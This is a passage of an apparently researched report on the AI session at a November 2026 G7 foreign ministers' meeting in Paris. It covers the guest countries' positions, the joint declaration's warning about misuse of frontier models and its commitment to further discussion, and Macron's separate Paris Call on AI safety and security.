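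Neither man is on record discussing frontier models specifically. Sisi's "risks" could mean fraud, unemployment, biased decisions or loss of control, and the Presidency does not specify which.

### The Saudi readout

Several news outlets published the same Saudi account of the Paris session. Arab News credits the Saudi Press Agency. The Saudi daily Al-Watan, which shares its name with the Egyptian paper El Watan, published an Arabic version, *وزير الخارجية يشارك في جلسة G7 بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), at 8:32 pm on 9 November. Asharq Al-Awsat published another English version, *Saudi FM Attends G7 Meeting in Paris* (2026), the next morning.

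In each of them, Prince Faisal only takes part or attends. Every other statement about AI has the session or the meeting as its subject. None of them uses "the minister stressed" or "the minister called for", the phrases used throughout the Egyptian account. It would therefore be wrong to report, on this evidence, that Saudi Arabia called for more international coordination on AI. Participants discussed it, and the prince may have supported it, opposed it or kept quiet.

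Arab News reports that the session discussed "frontier AI models", but Al-Watan's Arabic text has only "advanced models", and Asharq Al-Awsat translates it similarly. "Frontier" is a reasonable translation, since Arabic has no single settled term for it, but the word has a narrower technical meaning in English that the Saudi government may not have intended. The translations also differ slightly at the end, where Arab News has "security and stability", matching the Arabic, and Asharq Al-Awsat has "peace and stability".

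Al-Watan, unlike Arab News, presents the kingdom's participation in the Paris meetings as an extension of its active diplomatic role and of its wish to consult and coordinate with international partners on political, security and economic challenges. This is the closest the account comes to a Saudi position, but it doesn't mention AI and is general enough to apply to meetings on other subjects. Al-Watan also calls the session "G7+", so the label has some use in the Saudi press.

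The lack of reported remarks on AI from Prince Faisal may reflect how Saudi readouts are usually written. When he met the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, in Paris, Arab News again listed the topics (regional developments, diplomacy for stability and the safety of shipping) but not what either man argued. If Saudi readouts leave out the minister's views even on shipping, which matters greatly to the kingdom, the absence of his views on AI is weak evidence of indifference and does not show that he did not speak.

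### Prince Faisal's meetings and Saudi interests in AI

When Prince Faisal met South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, the two agreed to expand cooperation in nuclear energy, "cutting-edge technologies" and the defence industry, according to the Korean foreign ministry, as reported in IANS's *Top diplomats of South Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026). They also agreed that restoring free navigation in the Strait of Hormuz, which the Iran war had largely closed, was important. Cho expressed sympathy over recent attacks on Saudi Arabia by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls part of Yemen.

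"Cutting-edge technologies" may include AI, and South Korean companies produce much of the specialised memory used in AI chips. But the phrase comes from the Korean ministry and could equally refer to batteries or robots. It appears between nuclear energy and arms, so it more likely refers to industrial contracts than to rules for frontier models.

Like Abdelatty, the prince had more pressing business in Paris than AI. On Tuesday he attended a meeting with Qatar and a group of European governments known as the E4. According to Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in meeting with Qatar and European nations* (2026), they discussed the Middle East and Houthi attacks on civilians and infrastructure in Yemen and Saudi Arabia.

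The kingdom nevertheless has a great deal at stake in it. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, to build data centres and develop models and services. Such data centres depend on chips that American companies design and can export only under licence from Washington. In November 2025 the two governments signed a memorandum on AI, which the White House presented as giving the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology. The US Commerce Department then authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

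Saudi Arabia needs American permission for both chips and the strongest AI models. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June to comply with US restrictions, licensed chips in a Saudi data centre would not have helped a Saudi company that relied on those models. The government therefore has reason to be careful about what it publishes on AI security while the US secretary of state is in the same building. This may explain its bare readout, but that is an inference, and no Saudi official has given this reason.

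In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator also published for consultation a draft "Global AI Hub Law", which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's law. The draft's term "data embassies" is an analogy with the legal protection embassies have on foreign soil. The law is meant to reassure foreign customers about whose courts and police can reach their data. It has little to do with the risk that a powerful model might escape control or help someone build a weapon.

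The kingdom's contacts with France on AI were commercial too. In August 2026 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met executives of AI and games companies in France, including Ubisoft and Sony. Akhbaar 24's *السواحه يبحث مستقبل الذكاء الاصطناعي في فرنسا* (2026) lists the subjects as partnerships, the transfer of knowledge, training for Saudis, AI in games and entertainment, data security and quantum computing. Saudi Arabia was looking for partners and skills, whereas the foreign ministers' session was about strategic risk.

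### Access, safety and the rules

Egypt argued for access in general terms. Abdelatty wanted all countries to benefit from the technology and African and Arab ones to help develop it. That includes Saudi Arabia, but the two governments have different needs. Saudi Arabia can pay for data centres on a large scale and had already negotiated its own arrangement on chips directly with Washington. Egypt has less money to spend and has been promoting investment in the data sector and its position as a crossroads for submarine cables, which the Egyptian Gazette mentions in its report on the 2025 exhibition. An international framework that guaranteed access would therefore probably be worth more to Egypt than to Saudi Arabia, which might do better from a bilateral deal that few others have. Neither government has drawn this contrast itself.

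For both countries, the record is thinnest on safety. Egypt's clearest statement came in June, when Sisi said that countries should address and avert AI's risks. The Saudi readout includes the words "safe and responsible", but uses them to describe the session's discussion. Neither government's account of the Paris session mentions loss of control, incident reporting or testing models before release. The G7's digital ministers had discussed all of these topics three weeks earlier, without either country present. This doesn't show that the two ministers had no views on these questions, but neither can be cited in support of a particular safety measure.

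Saudi Arabia and Egypt differ most sharply over who should write the rules. Egypt favours the UN and wants African and Arab governments involved from the start. As far as the published account shows, it objects to being left out of the rule-making, not to any rule the G7 has proposed. Saudi Arabia took no public position on this question in Paris. Its readout refers to "international coordination", which could mean a UN framework, a G7 arrangement with selected partners or a series of bilateral deals. The kingdom's agreements with Washington show only that it is comfortable with bilateral deals.

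## South Korea, Brazil and Ukraine

South Korea, Brazil and Ukraine, the other three invited partners, left less of a record than Egypt or Saudi Arabia. No known foreign ministry statement or news report records what their ministers said in the AI session. The available material covers their reasons for attending, agendas, bilateral talks and older speeches. It gives a fair idea of what each government wanted in Paris, but it is not evidence of what any of the ministers told the others about AI.

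### South Korea's reasons for attending

Four days before the meeting, South Korean foreign ministry spokesperson Park Doo-soon told reporters that Seoul was attending to strengthen its partnership with G7 members and its standing as a "globally responsible country", according to The Korea Herald. Both reasons concern South Korea's place among the rich democracies and would apply equally to a meeting on another subject. The ministry mentioned AI only as one of the subjects it expected to come up.

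France had already invited South Korea to the Évian summit and to both of the year's formal foreign ministers' meetings, so its attendance in November was close to routine. Regular invitations are valuable in themselves to a country outside the group, and South Korean politicians have talked for years about joining an enlarged G7.

South Korea had more to contribute on frontier AI than the announcement suggests. In May 2024 it co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with Britain. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and South Korea's Samsung and Naver, promised there to publish plans for managing severe risks from their frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the largest models throughout their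 life cycle. Few other governments at the Paris meeting had a similar law. There is no sign of whether Cho Hyun, the foreign minister, brought up the summit or the act in the session.

### Cho's talks with Barrot, Rubio and Anand

Cho's bilateral meetings are better documented. On Monday he and Jean-Noël Barrot reviewed bilateral relations, which the two governments had raised to a "strategic partnership" in 2026, the 140th anniversary of diplomatic ties. They agreed to expand cooperation in areas such as high-tech industries, and Cho asked France to keep supporting Korean companies in Europe. The Korean ministry's account, carried by The Korea Herald, mentions AI only as a topic of the wider G7 meeting. "High-tech industries" may include AI, but the request about Korean companies suggests that they mostly discussed trade.

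Cho also held separate talks with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the Canadian foreign minister, Anita Anand. Haberler's *Güney Kore Dışişleri Bakanı Cho, Paris'te Rubio ve Anand ile görüştü* (2026) lists North Korea, high-level contacts, and cooperation in AI, defence and supply chains as the subjects of the two conversations, but doesn't specify which were discussed in each. Jooheon Kim's *South Korea’s top diplomat discusses North Korea with US, Ukraine counterparts* (2026) dates the meeting with Rubio to Tuesday, the day after the AI session, and mentions bilateral relations and North Korea.

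The conversation with Rubio, the one with Anand, or both could have covered AI. Rubio's government controls exports of the advanced chips for which South Korean companies make memory. Canada's proposal for a board to test models before release would have been an obvious subject with Anand, but Haberler's summary does not mention it. The summary lists AI with defence and supply chains as a field for cooperation, which suggests contracts and industrial policy more than testing or incident reporting. Neither conversation is therefore evidence that South Korea supports the Canadian proposal.

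A meeting in San Francisco on 16 November gives a clearer idea of what Seoul meant by cooperation on AI, at least with Washington. South Korea's second vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. According to The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026), Kim Jina stressed South Korea's abilities across the "AI value chain", meaning everything from chips to finished services. She presented plans for large projects in semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", which usually means AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Helberg proposed more collaboration between companies from the two countries.

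The vice minister also asked for American support for the investment projects in the United States that South Korea had announced in October, and for assurance that Korean businesspeople could reliably travel there to carry them out. The day before, she had attended a retreat of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that works on secure supply chains for chips and AI. During the visit she signed the San Francisco Declaration.

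Regulation came up once in the published account of these talks, when the vice minister explained the aims of the AI Basic Act. The act was relevant to Helberg because it also covers foreign companies that serve the Korean market. The account does not report any discussion of dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The meeting took place after the G7 session and involved different people, so it is evidence of South Korean policy in November, not of what Cho said in Paris.

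### Lee's argument at Évian

President Lee Jae Myung had made a different case about AI on 16 June, the day before the leaders' working lunch on the subject. He spoke in the Évian summit's first expanded session, on new partnerships and international solidarity. *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (Audouin, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's official website, describes the session as a discussion of development cooperation at a time of shrinking aid. The leaders of India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt attended as guests alongside Lee, as did the presidents of the World Bank and the African Development Bank.

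Lee mainly argued that sharing the results of AI progress with every country, and growing together, mattered most. Moon Jang-won's *李 "AI 발전 결과, 모든 세계가 공유하는 게 중요"* (2026), a report in Korean, gives the fullest account of his reasoning. Lee called the AI revolution both a challenge and an opportunity for growth, and said that many developing countries lacked adequate access to the opportunity. He argued that donors should therefore support these countries, so that gaps in technology do not become gaps in growth. He called the goal a "global AI basic society", in which all of humanity enjoys the benefits of AI. The phrase extends a term from his domestic politics, where a "basic society" guarantees everyone a decent minimum.

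Lee then argued that, with aid budgets for the poorest countries falling, private investment and the partner countries' own funds have to open a new path to growth. He said public money should help attract the rest. His example was KOICA, South Korea's aid agency, which had supported 12 local start-ups in farming, energy and the environment in Indonesia over five years. A grant of $1 million had brought in $50 million of private investment. Lee wanted aid to lead to investment, which would then lead to self-reliance.

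The example supports his argument about finance better than his argument about AI. Moon does not describe the Indonesian start-ups as AI companies, and some of the private money might have come without the grant. A country that lacks AI also needs things that a small grant cannot provide: electricity, data centres and, for the strongest models, the consent of the companies that own them and of the American government. Neither account of his speech mentions Anthropic's withdrawal of its two newest models three days earlier, the most striking case of unequal access that month.

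Lee's case for sharing is compatible with the deals his diplomats pursued in November, because South Korea sells chips and wants to sell AI services, and it would have more customers if more countries could use AI. But the emphasis had changed by November. The published accounts of Cho's and Kim Jina's meetings describe cooperation with rich partners, and none includes Lee's call on behalf of developing countries. Cho may have repeated it in the AI session, where Egypt's minister made a similar plea, but there is no evidence that he did.

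### Vieira in Paris

Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, represented his country in Paris. The Brazilian foreign ministry, known as Itamaraty, expected his programme to include debates on AI, global governance and stability in the Middle East, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Brasil marca presença em reunião do G7 sobre Oriente Médio* (2026). This programme and the photograph of Vieira in Paris that Monday make it likely, but not certain, that he attended the AI session, because the programme was only a plan and the source for it is a Russian state outlet. The article does not indicate what he intended to say about AI.

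AI was unlikely to attract much attention in Brazil. Sputnik Brasil's headline mentioned the Middle East and global governance but not AI. The outlet also reported, citing diplomats who had spoken to an international news agency, that the meeting would let American allies judge whether Donald Trump's foreign policy might change after the US midterm elections.

Afterwards the Brazilian press wrote mostly about the bilateral talks that Vieira and Rubio had been expected to hold but did not. The two instead spoke briefly at the end of a session on the Middle East. Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Vieira e Rubio têm breve conversa no G7* (2026), which draws on Lauro Jardim's column in the newspaper O Globo, reports that they agreed to keep a channel of communication open and to arrange a conversation before the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Vieira attended a private dinner for the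 ministers at the Eiffel Tower, but Rubio did not. The article attributes the tension between the governments to a trip to the United States by Flávio Bolsonaro, a politician from the opposition Liberal Party, and to Trump's comments on Brazil's electoral process.

Contact with Rubio matters for AI because access to frontier models depends heavily on Washington. South Korea's minister had a proper meeting with him and could discuss access there. Brazil's minister spoke with him briefly at the end of a session on another subject, and AI does not appear among the topics they discussed.

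### Brazil, the UN and developing countries

The clearest statements of Brazil's position on AI governance predate the Paris meeting. Vieira set out the position at France's AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. On a panel about effective and inclusive governance, he called for international rules that involve institutions such as the UN, and for an inclusive process with adequate representation of developing countries. He warned that an uncontrolled AI revolution "in the hands of a few actors" could seriously harm democratic systems, according to O Mundo Diplomático, a Brazilian website on diplomacy. He met Barrot the same day, so the French minister who invited him in November 2026 knew his views.

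In July 2025, when Brazil chaired the BRICS group of large emerging economies, the group's leaders adopted a statement on AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro. It put the UN at the centre of global governance and asked for help for developing countries to build their own abilities. China, Russia and India helped negotiate the wording, but Brazil hosted the summit and made AI one of its priorities, and the statement matches what Vieira had said in Paris five months earlier.

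This position rests on two arguments. The first is that if a few companies and countries control AI, they can influence elections and public debate elsewhere, and the people affected have no vote on it. The second is about fairness, since rules written by rich countries will probably protect those countries' interests. A sceptic could reply that the UN is slow, that its nearly 200 members rarely agree on anything strict, and that the few governments with frontier companies under their jurisdiction could act much faster. Brazil would presumably answer that fast rules without broad consent do not last, though Vieira did not address this in the remarks that O Mundo Diplomático reports.

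Brazil has used the G7 to make its case without endorsing all of the group's texts. Before President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attended the Évian summit in June, his tenth G7 summit as a guest, Correio do Povo's *Lula vai cobrar ajuda ao desenvolvimento e nova governança global* reported that he would press for development aid and a new form of global governance. Brazil endorsed a text on protecting minors at the end of the summit but rejected others, according to *G7 encerra cúpula com adesão parcial do Brasil* (Levorato, 2026). The G7's digital ministers then invited Brazil to one part of their October meeting, on protecting young people online. Having rejected G7 texts in June, Brazil is unlikely to accept the group's lead on frontier AI merely because France invited its minister to the debate.

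### Ukraine's minister and the Tuesday session

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, most likely missed the AI session. On 6 November a French foreign ministry official told the news site European Pravda that Sybiha would take part in a separate G7 session on support for Ukraine on Tuesday 10 November, as *G7 10 листопада в Парижі проведе окреме засідання щодо України* (BlackSeaNews, 2026) reported. On Monday afternoon, at about the time the ministers began work in Paris, BlackSeaNews published the Ukrainian foreign ministry's plan for the visit. It covered only Tuesday, when Sybiha would coordinate positions on peace efforts and brief allies on the battlefield, the effects of Russian strikes and Ukraine's most urgent needs.

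The ministry's account of the visit also suggests that Sybiha did not attend Monday's AI session. *ППО, енергетика та санкції* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal on Tuesday morning, reports that the ministry described his talks with Barrot as the start of Ukraine's participation in the G7 meeting. If participation began with those talks, Sybiha could have attended the session only if he met Barrot before it, and the ministry had announced no such meeting for Monday.

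Ukrainian officials were in Paris on Monday for the Chornobyl donors' conference, and one of them could have taken Ukraine's seat in the AI session, but no known account places any Ukrainian official there. The Ukrainian ministry calls Tuesday's separate session "G7+Ukraine", which could be confused with Monday's AI session because some Saudi reports call the latter "G7+".

On Tuesday the ministers discussed air defence, steps towards a just peace, more sanctions on Russia and the protection of Europe's security order, 24 Kanal reported, citing the Ukrainian ministry's announcement. In his summary, which 24 Kanal covered the next morning, Sybiha also listed limits on Russia's "shadow fleet" (the ageing tankers that carry its oil despite sanctions), proposals for safe shipping in the Black Sea and a humanitarian mission in the town of Oleshky. He wanted to use the diplomatic momentum to reach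 a full ceasefire, along with steps to reduce tension and build confidence. Kim reports that Sybiha also met Cho on Tuesday and that they discussed North Korea.

These accounts do not mention AI in warfare or cyber defence. Some of what Sybiha asked for could involve AI, since modern air defence relies on software to pick out and track incoming drones, but a request for air defence is not a statement about AI. The best-known Ukrainian position on the subject dates from September 2025, when President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that the world was in the most destructive arms race in its history, because this one included AI. He asked for global rules on the use of AI in weapons, which he considered as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

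Zelensky was speaking for a country that uses the technology itself. Ukrainian and Russian forces jam each other's drones, and both have developed drones that can keep flying at a target after losing contact with the operator. Ukraine has more direct experience of AI in war than any other guest at the Paris meeting. The organisers had assigned Ukraine's foreign minister to the talks on the war, so he probably missed the session on AI and international security.

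### What each wanted from other governments

South Korean diplomats sought industrial cooperation with rich, technologically advanced countries, and Lee wanted the benefits to spread further through aid and private investment. The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 leaders discussed in June could suit South Korea well, because it is an American ally and supplies chips. Brazil would have more to fear from such a scheme while its relations with Washington are strained. The UN, which Brazil prefers, would give it a say that does not depend on American goodwill. Lee's speech described developing countries mainly as recipients of support, whereas Vieira wanted them to help write the rules, which is close to what Egypt asked for in November.

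Ukraine asked the G7 for help in the war, but there is no sign that it asked for anything on AI. The rules Zelensky had called for would be hard to get from any forum open to him. Russia is not in the G7, so a G7 agreement would not bind it, and it can veto a Security Council resolution. The new UN panel and dialogue on AI do not cover military uses.

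## The G7 members and their joint declaration

The G7 foreign ministers and the EU's High Representative issued their joint declaration without the five guests. The declaration is the best evidence of what the members could agree on about AI, because individual ministers, except the host, Jean-Noël Barrot, spoke to the press in Paris mostly about other subjects.

### Barrot's request for new coordination

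On Tuesday 10 November, Barrot said that the ministers had discussed AI and that it required a new form of coordination that would also involve foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026). The Turkish headline could mean either that he wanted this coordination inside the G7 or that he only used the G7 meeting to ask for it. He may have meant the high-level group that the digital ministers considered in October.

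Foreign ministers can do some things that digital ministers cannot, such as jointly holding a state responsible for an attack. In the declaration, for example, the ministers "recognized" Britain's finding that Iran was involved in an incident on 27 September at RAF Fairford, an air base in England. If a government used a frontier model to attack another country's power grid, the victim would want a similar statement from its allies. Such a statement would have been of little use after the Hugging Face break-in, which no state had ordered. In a case like that, foreign ministers could mainly help governments exchange information quickly.

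President Emmanuel Macron had also argued for cooperation at the close of the Évian summit in June, when he called for better regulation of AI and warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. He was probably thinking of the American restrictions on Anthropic's models.

### The other members' ministers

**Germany.** Before leaving for Paris, Johann Wadephul argued that the world needed frequent international meetings more than ever and that Germany used its place in them to protect European interests. His statement, which the German Federal Foreign Office published in its preview, does not mention AI. But the ministry named AI's opportunities and risks in the preview's opening paragraph, alongside Ukraine and the Middle East.

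**Japan.** Toshimitsu Motegi told a press conference that the G7 ministers had confirmed their cooperation on emerging technology and economic security, according to the news agency Jiji Press in *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026). Diplomats usually count AI as an emerging technology, but the report's example is measures against the theft of crypto assets, a suspected source of money for North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

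**United States.** In Paris, just after the midterm elections, Marco Rubio told reporters that the president had always been the "number one factor" in foreign policy and would remain so. It was his most widely reported remark there. It matters for AI because Rubio's agreement to a non-binding declaration means little if the president decides otherwise.

**Canada.** The advance notice that Anita Anand would lead discussions on AI does not show what she told the other ministers.

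**United Kingdom.** The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office released the declaration as a joint press release with Ed Miliband. His name is therefore on its passage about AI, but the wording is the G7's.

**Italy.** Antonio Tajani also joined the declaration. The ministers praised projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, chaired by Italy, which support Ukraine's civilian defences against cyberattacks. These projects are not about frontier AI.

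**European Union.** The High Representative also joined the declaration. At Évian, Ursula von der Leyen made the EU's clearest statement on AI within the G7 that year. She argued that the EU and the United States had to be strong partners on AI because they used each other's trusted technology and their financial systems were linked, B.T. reported, citing AFP.

Ministers at such meetings often brief their national press separately, so any of them may have spoken about AI in Paris.

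### A declaration with seventeen headings

Barrot announced on Tuesday that the ministers had adopted a 12-page statement. They had not released it by late that night, according to Jiji Press. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs and the British government both published the English text on Wednesday 11 November.

The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists the headings in order in *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026). The first eight cover countries and regions: Ukraine, the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific, Sudan, the Horn of Africa, Haiti, Cuba and Venezuela. The other nine cover themes:

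1. UN reform and more efficient humanitarian aid
2. Food security and nutrition
3. Forced displacement
4. Malicious hybrid activities
5. Transnational organised crime
6. Maritime and port security
7. The resilience of critical satellite infrastructure
8. Frontier models
9. Economic security and critical minerals

Frontier models are therefore sixteenth of seventeen. This position alone does not mean that the ministers cared little about them, since critical minerals came last and the ministers still had concrete results to report on that subject. They welcomed the growth of an alliance for producing these minerals that began under Canada's presidency in 2025, and they stressed the importance of a G7 platform for responding jointly to economic coercion.

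The sections just before the one on AI also contain practical measures. The G7 launched a network with Brazil and South Korea, two of the guests in Paris, to protect ports from drug smugglers. On satellites, the ministers encouraged cooperation in sharing information about incidents and practising recovery from them. They took account of ground stations, control centres and power supplies as well as the satellites.

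Governments could easily adapt both measures to AI. They could share reports of incidents involving frontier models and include guests in a permanent network. In October, the digital ministers' chair had recorded a need to share information about AI incidents. The foreign ministers took up that kind of cooperation for satellites, but as far as the press summaries show, they promised only further discussion on AI.

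### The passage on frontier models

Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised the passage on AI in Japanese, using its own translation of the English text, and Haberler summarised it in Turkish. These summaries are good evidence of the passage's main points, but not of its exact wording.

According to the Japanese account, the ministers first recognised that frontier models offer scientific and economic opportunities. They then warned that malicious actors, both states and non-state groups, could misuse the models for three purposes:

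- carrying out cyberattacks
- committing crimes
- acquiring or strengthening chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities

The Turkish summary also mentions malicious actors, cyberattacks and crime. It does not mention weapons, but it is only two sentences long.

The digital ministers' *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (G7 Research Group, University of Toronto, 2026) had already included much of this in May. The foreign ministers added nuclear and explosive capabilities, which completes the standard list that security officials use for such threats. Their reference to "acquiring or strengthening" these capabilities covers two dangers. A small group might use a model to gain a capability it lacks, and a state might use one to improve an existing weapons programme.

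The ministers also included states among the malicious actors, which brought the subject closer to their own work. Police can pursue a criminal group, but responding to a hostile government calls for sanctions, public blame or negotiation. The ministers did not accuse China in this passage. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the declaration names China in only two places, over its support for Russia's war and its activities east of Taiwan. Since the ministers were willing to criticise Beijing there, diplomatic politeness alone does not explain the general wording on AI.

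Neither summary explains what "crime" covers. The ministers dealt with North Korea's crypto thefts and cybercrime under the Indo-Pacific heading, and with transnational organised crime under its own. The AI passage may therefore refer to the use of models in these crimes.

The ministers promised to continue their discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun does not name. This is a weak commitment compared with the one on Ukraine, in which they "decided to step up" financial and material support for the country's energy system before winter. Neither summary mentions a deadline, a budget or a new body for AI.

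The Hiroshima process is poorly suited to part of this work. Developers can use the process's voluntary reports to explain how they stop customers from misusing their models, but the process can do little about a hostile government that builds its own model or steals one. It also offers little protection against the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because a developer cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it.

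Haberler also reports that the ministers stressed the need to strengthen *güvenlik* in AI governance. The Turkish word can mean either "security", which would fit the warning about malicious actors, or "safety", which would go beyond it. It is unclear from the word alone which they meant.

### Loss of control, military use and the guests

Neither summary mentions loss of control, so the term is probably absent from the declaration. The omission in Nihon Jiji Shimbun is the stronger evidence. The site had reported in October that the digital ministers' chair counted loss of control among the risks, so its reporters had reason to notice if the foreign ministers used the term. But its article on the 12-page declaration has only two sentences about AI and may have left the term out.

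The ministers' declaration does not contain the term "loss of control", but their choice of the Hiroshima process means they could continue to discuss the subject there. In the process's code of conduct, adopted in 2023, the G7 asked developers to consider the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models, both of which are possible routes to a loss of control.

The summaries also do not mention the G7 countries' own military use of AI. The weapons in the passage are those that malicious actors might obtain. The German Foreign Office had expected the ministers to discuss AI's effects on "peace and security". That phrase is broad enough to include whether a machine may choose a target without human approval and how far commanders may rely on a model's advice during a crisis, but neither summary indicates that the ministers discussed these questions.

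The declaration's opening sentence mentions neither the guests nor the expanded session on AI. Among the guest countries, Brazil and South Korea appear later as partners in the ports network, and Saudi Arabia appears in the ministers' call for the Houthis to stop attacking it. Neither summary mentions the guests in connection with AI. The declaration therefore does not confirm who attended Monday's session or indicate that the members took up Egypt's request for frameworks that benefit all countries.

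### The Niagara statement of November 2025

The G7 foreign ministers had not mentioned AI in their statement a year earlier, when they met in the Niagara region on 11 and 12 November 2025 under Canada's presidency. The German Federal Foreign Office published the full text as *Joint Statement of G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in the Niagara Region* (2025). It has nine headings, from Ukraine to critical minerals. The ministers came closest to the subject when they expressed concern about North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and promised action against hybrid threats, including those to undersea infrastructure.

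AI thus went from no mention to its own heading in one year. The table shows how the G7's texts on the subject changed.

| Text | Who issued it | Misuse | Loss of control | Next step on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niagara statement, November 2025 | Foreign ministers and EU High Representative | AI not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Digital declaration, May 2026 | Digital ministers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Not mentioned | Start discussions on comparing risk frameworks |
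| Chair's statement, October 2026 | French presidency | As in May | Mentioned | Coordinate on risks and incidents; consider a high-level group |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Foreign ministers and EU High Representative | Cyberattacks; crime; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities | Not in the press summaries | Continue discussions through the Hiroshima process and other channels |

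The Niagara statement includes more detail about its guests than the Paris declaration does. In its opening paragraph, the ministers welcomed their colleagues from Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa and Ukraine, and listed the subjects they had discussed with them: maritime security, critical minerals, economic resilience and energy security. A similar sentence in the Paris declaration would have established who the guests were and which of them discussed AI. Four of the seven Niagara guests came to Paris, where Egypt joined them.

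### Agreement or lowest common denominator

The members very likely agreed about misuse. No G7 government wants criminals or hostile states to use a model to attack a hospital or develop a biological weapon, and the digital ministers had already agreed on similar language in May. The members also gave up little by adding states and nuclear capabilities to the warning.

Access to AI models was more contentious, as the American restrictions on Anthropic's newest models had shown in June. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), backed by leaders and companies, opens with the aim of making advanced AI "widely available to all". Neither summary of the G7 declaration mentions access to models, although the issue directly affected every member except the United States.

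Elsewhere in the declaration, the ministers handled differences between Washington and the Europeans by including a sentence for each side. They supported "US-led efforts" to negotiate peace in Ukraine, then insisted that talks on Europe's future security must include the Europeans. On the Strait of Hormuz, they stressed the importance of the US military's work in clearing mines and escorting ships, then recognised the role of a separate initiative led by France and Britain. From the summaries, the ministers do not appear to have attempted a similar compromise on AI, which might have accepted American security checks on the strongest models while promising allies reliable access.

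Loss of control may be another case. The French presidency included it in its own statement in October, but the digital ministers' agreed declaration in May omitted it, and the foreign ministers' declaration in November probably does too. An objection from at least one member would explain this, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun does not report one. The foreign ministers may instead have left the subject to the digital ministers, or the drafters may have wanted a short passage in a text that already had sixteen other headings.

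Barrot's remarks on Tuesday point more clearly to a compromise. He told the press that AI required new coordination involving foreign ministers, but the declaration adopted at the same meeting apparently relied on the Hiroshima process and further talks. France held the presidency and had the most influence over the first draft. If Barrot still had to call for new coordination in public, he probably had not secured it in the text. The members therefore seem to have agreed on the danger of misuse but adopted only the minimum response that all of them would accept.

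### Human control after the Paris meeting

The United States was one of two G7 members that soon discussed human control of AI with countries outside the group. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China talked about AI in Shenzhen later in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The talks suggest that the United States was willing to discuss human control with its main rival, but they do not show what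 it would have accepted in a G7 text.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a larger group that includes China and three of the Paris guests: Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

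## The Paris Call for AI safety and security, signed the same day

While the G7 foreign ministers were meeting elsewhere in Paris on Monday 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a separate meeting on AI at the Élysée Palace, where political leaders and company heads agreed the Paris Call. The Paris Peace Forum also opened that day (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and AI was discussed at all three gatherings.

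### The meeting at the Élysée

Macron wrote on X that he had brought together about 50 people, some in Paris and others online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The British government's readout, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes the meeting as a call that Macron chaired.

The fullest list of participants comes from the German news agency dpa, which cites the Élysée in a report for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The leaders of eight countries joined Macron: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD also took part. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. No official representative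 of the European Union was on the list, which dpa found notable given the EU's role in making common rules.

There is no sign of a formal link between the Call and the foreign ministers' session. Macron convened leaders and executives, while Jean-Noël Barrot received foreign ministers, and dpa names no foreign minister among the participants at the Élysée. The Call cites the G7 leaders' discussion at Évian but not the ministers' session. Three days before the signing, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists as part of "Global Tech Thinkers", which is not a G7 format.

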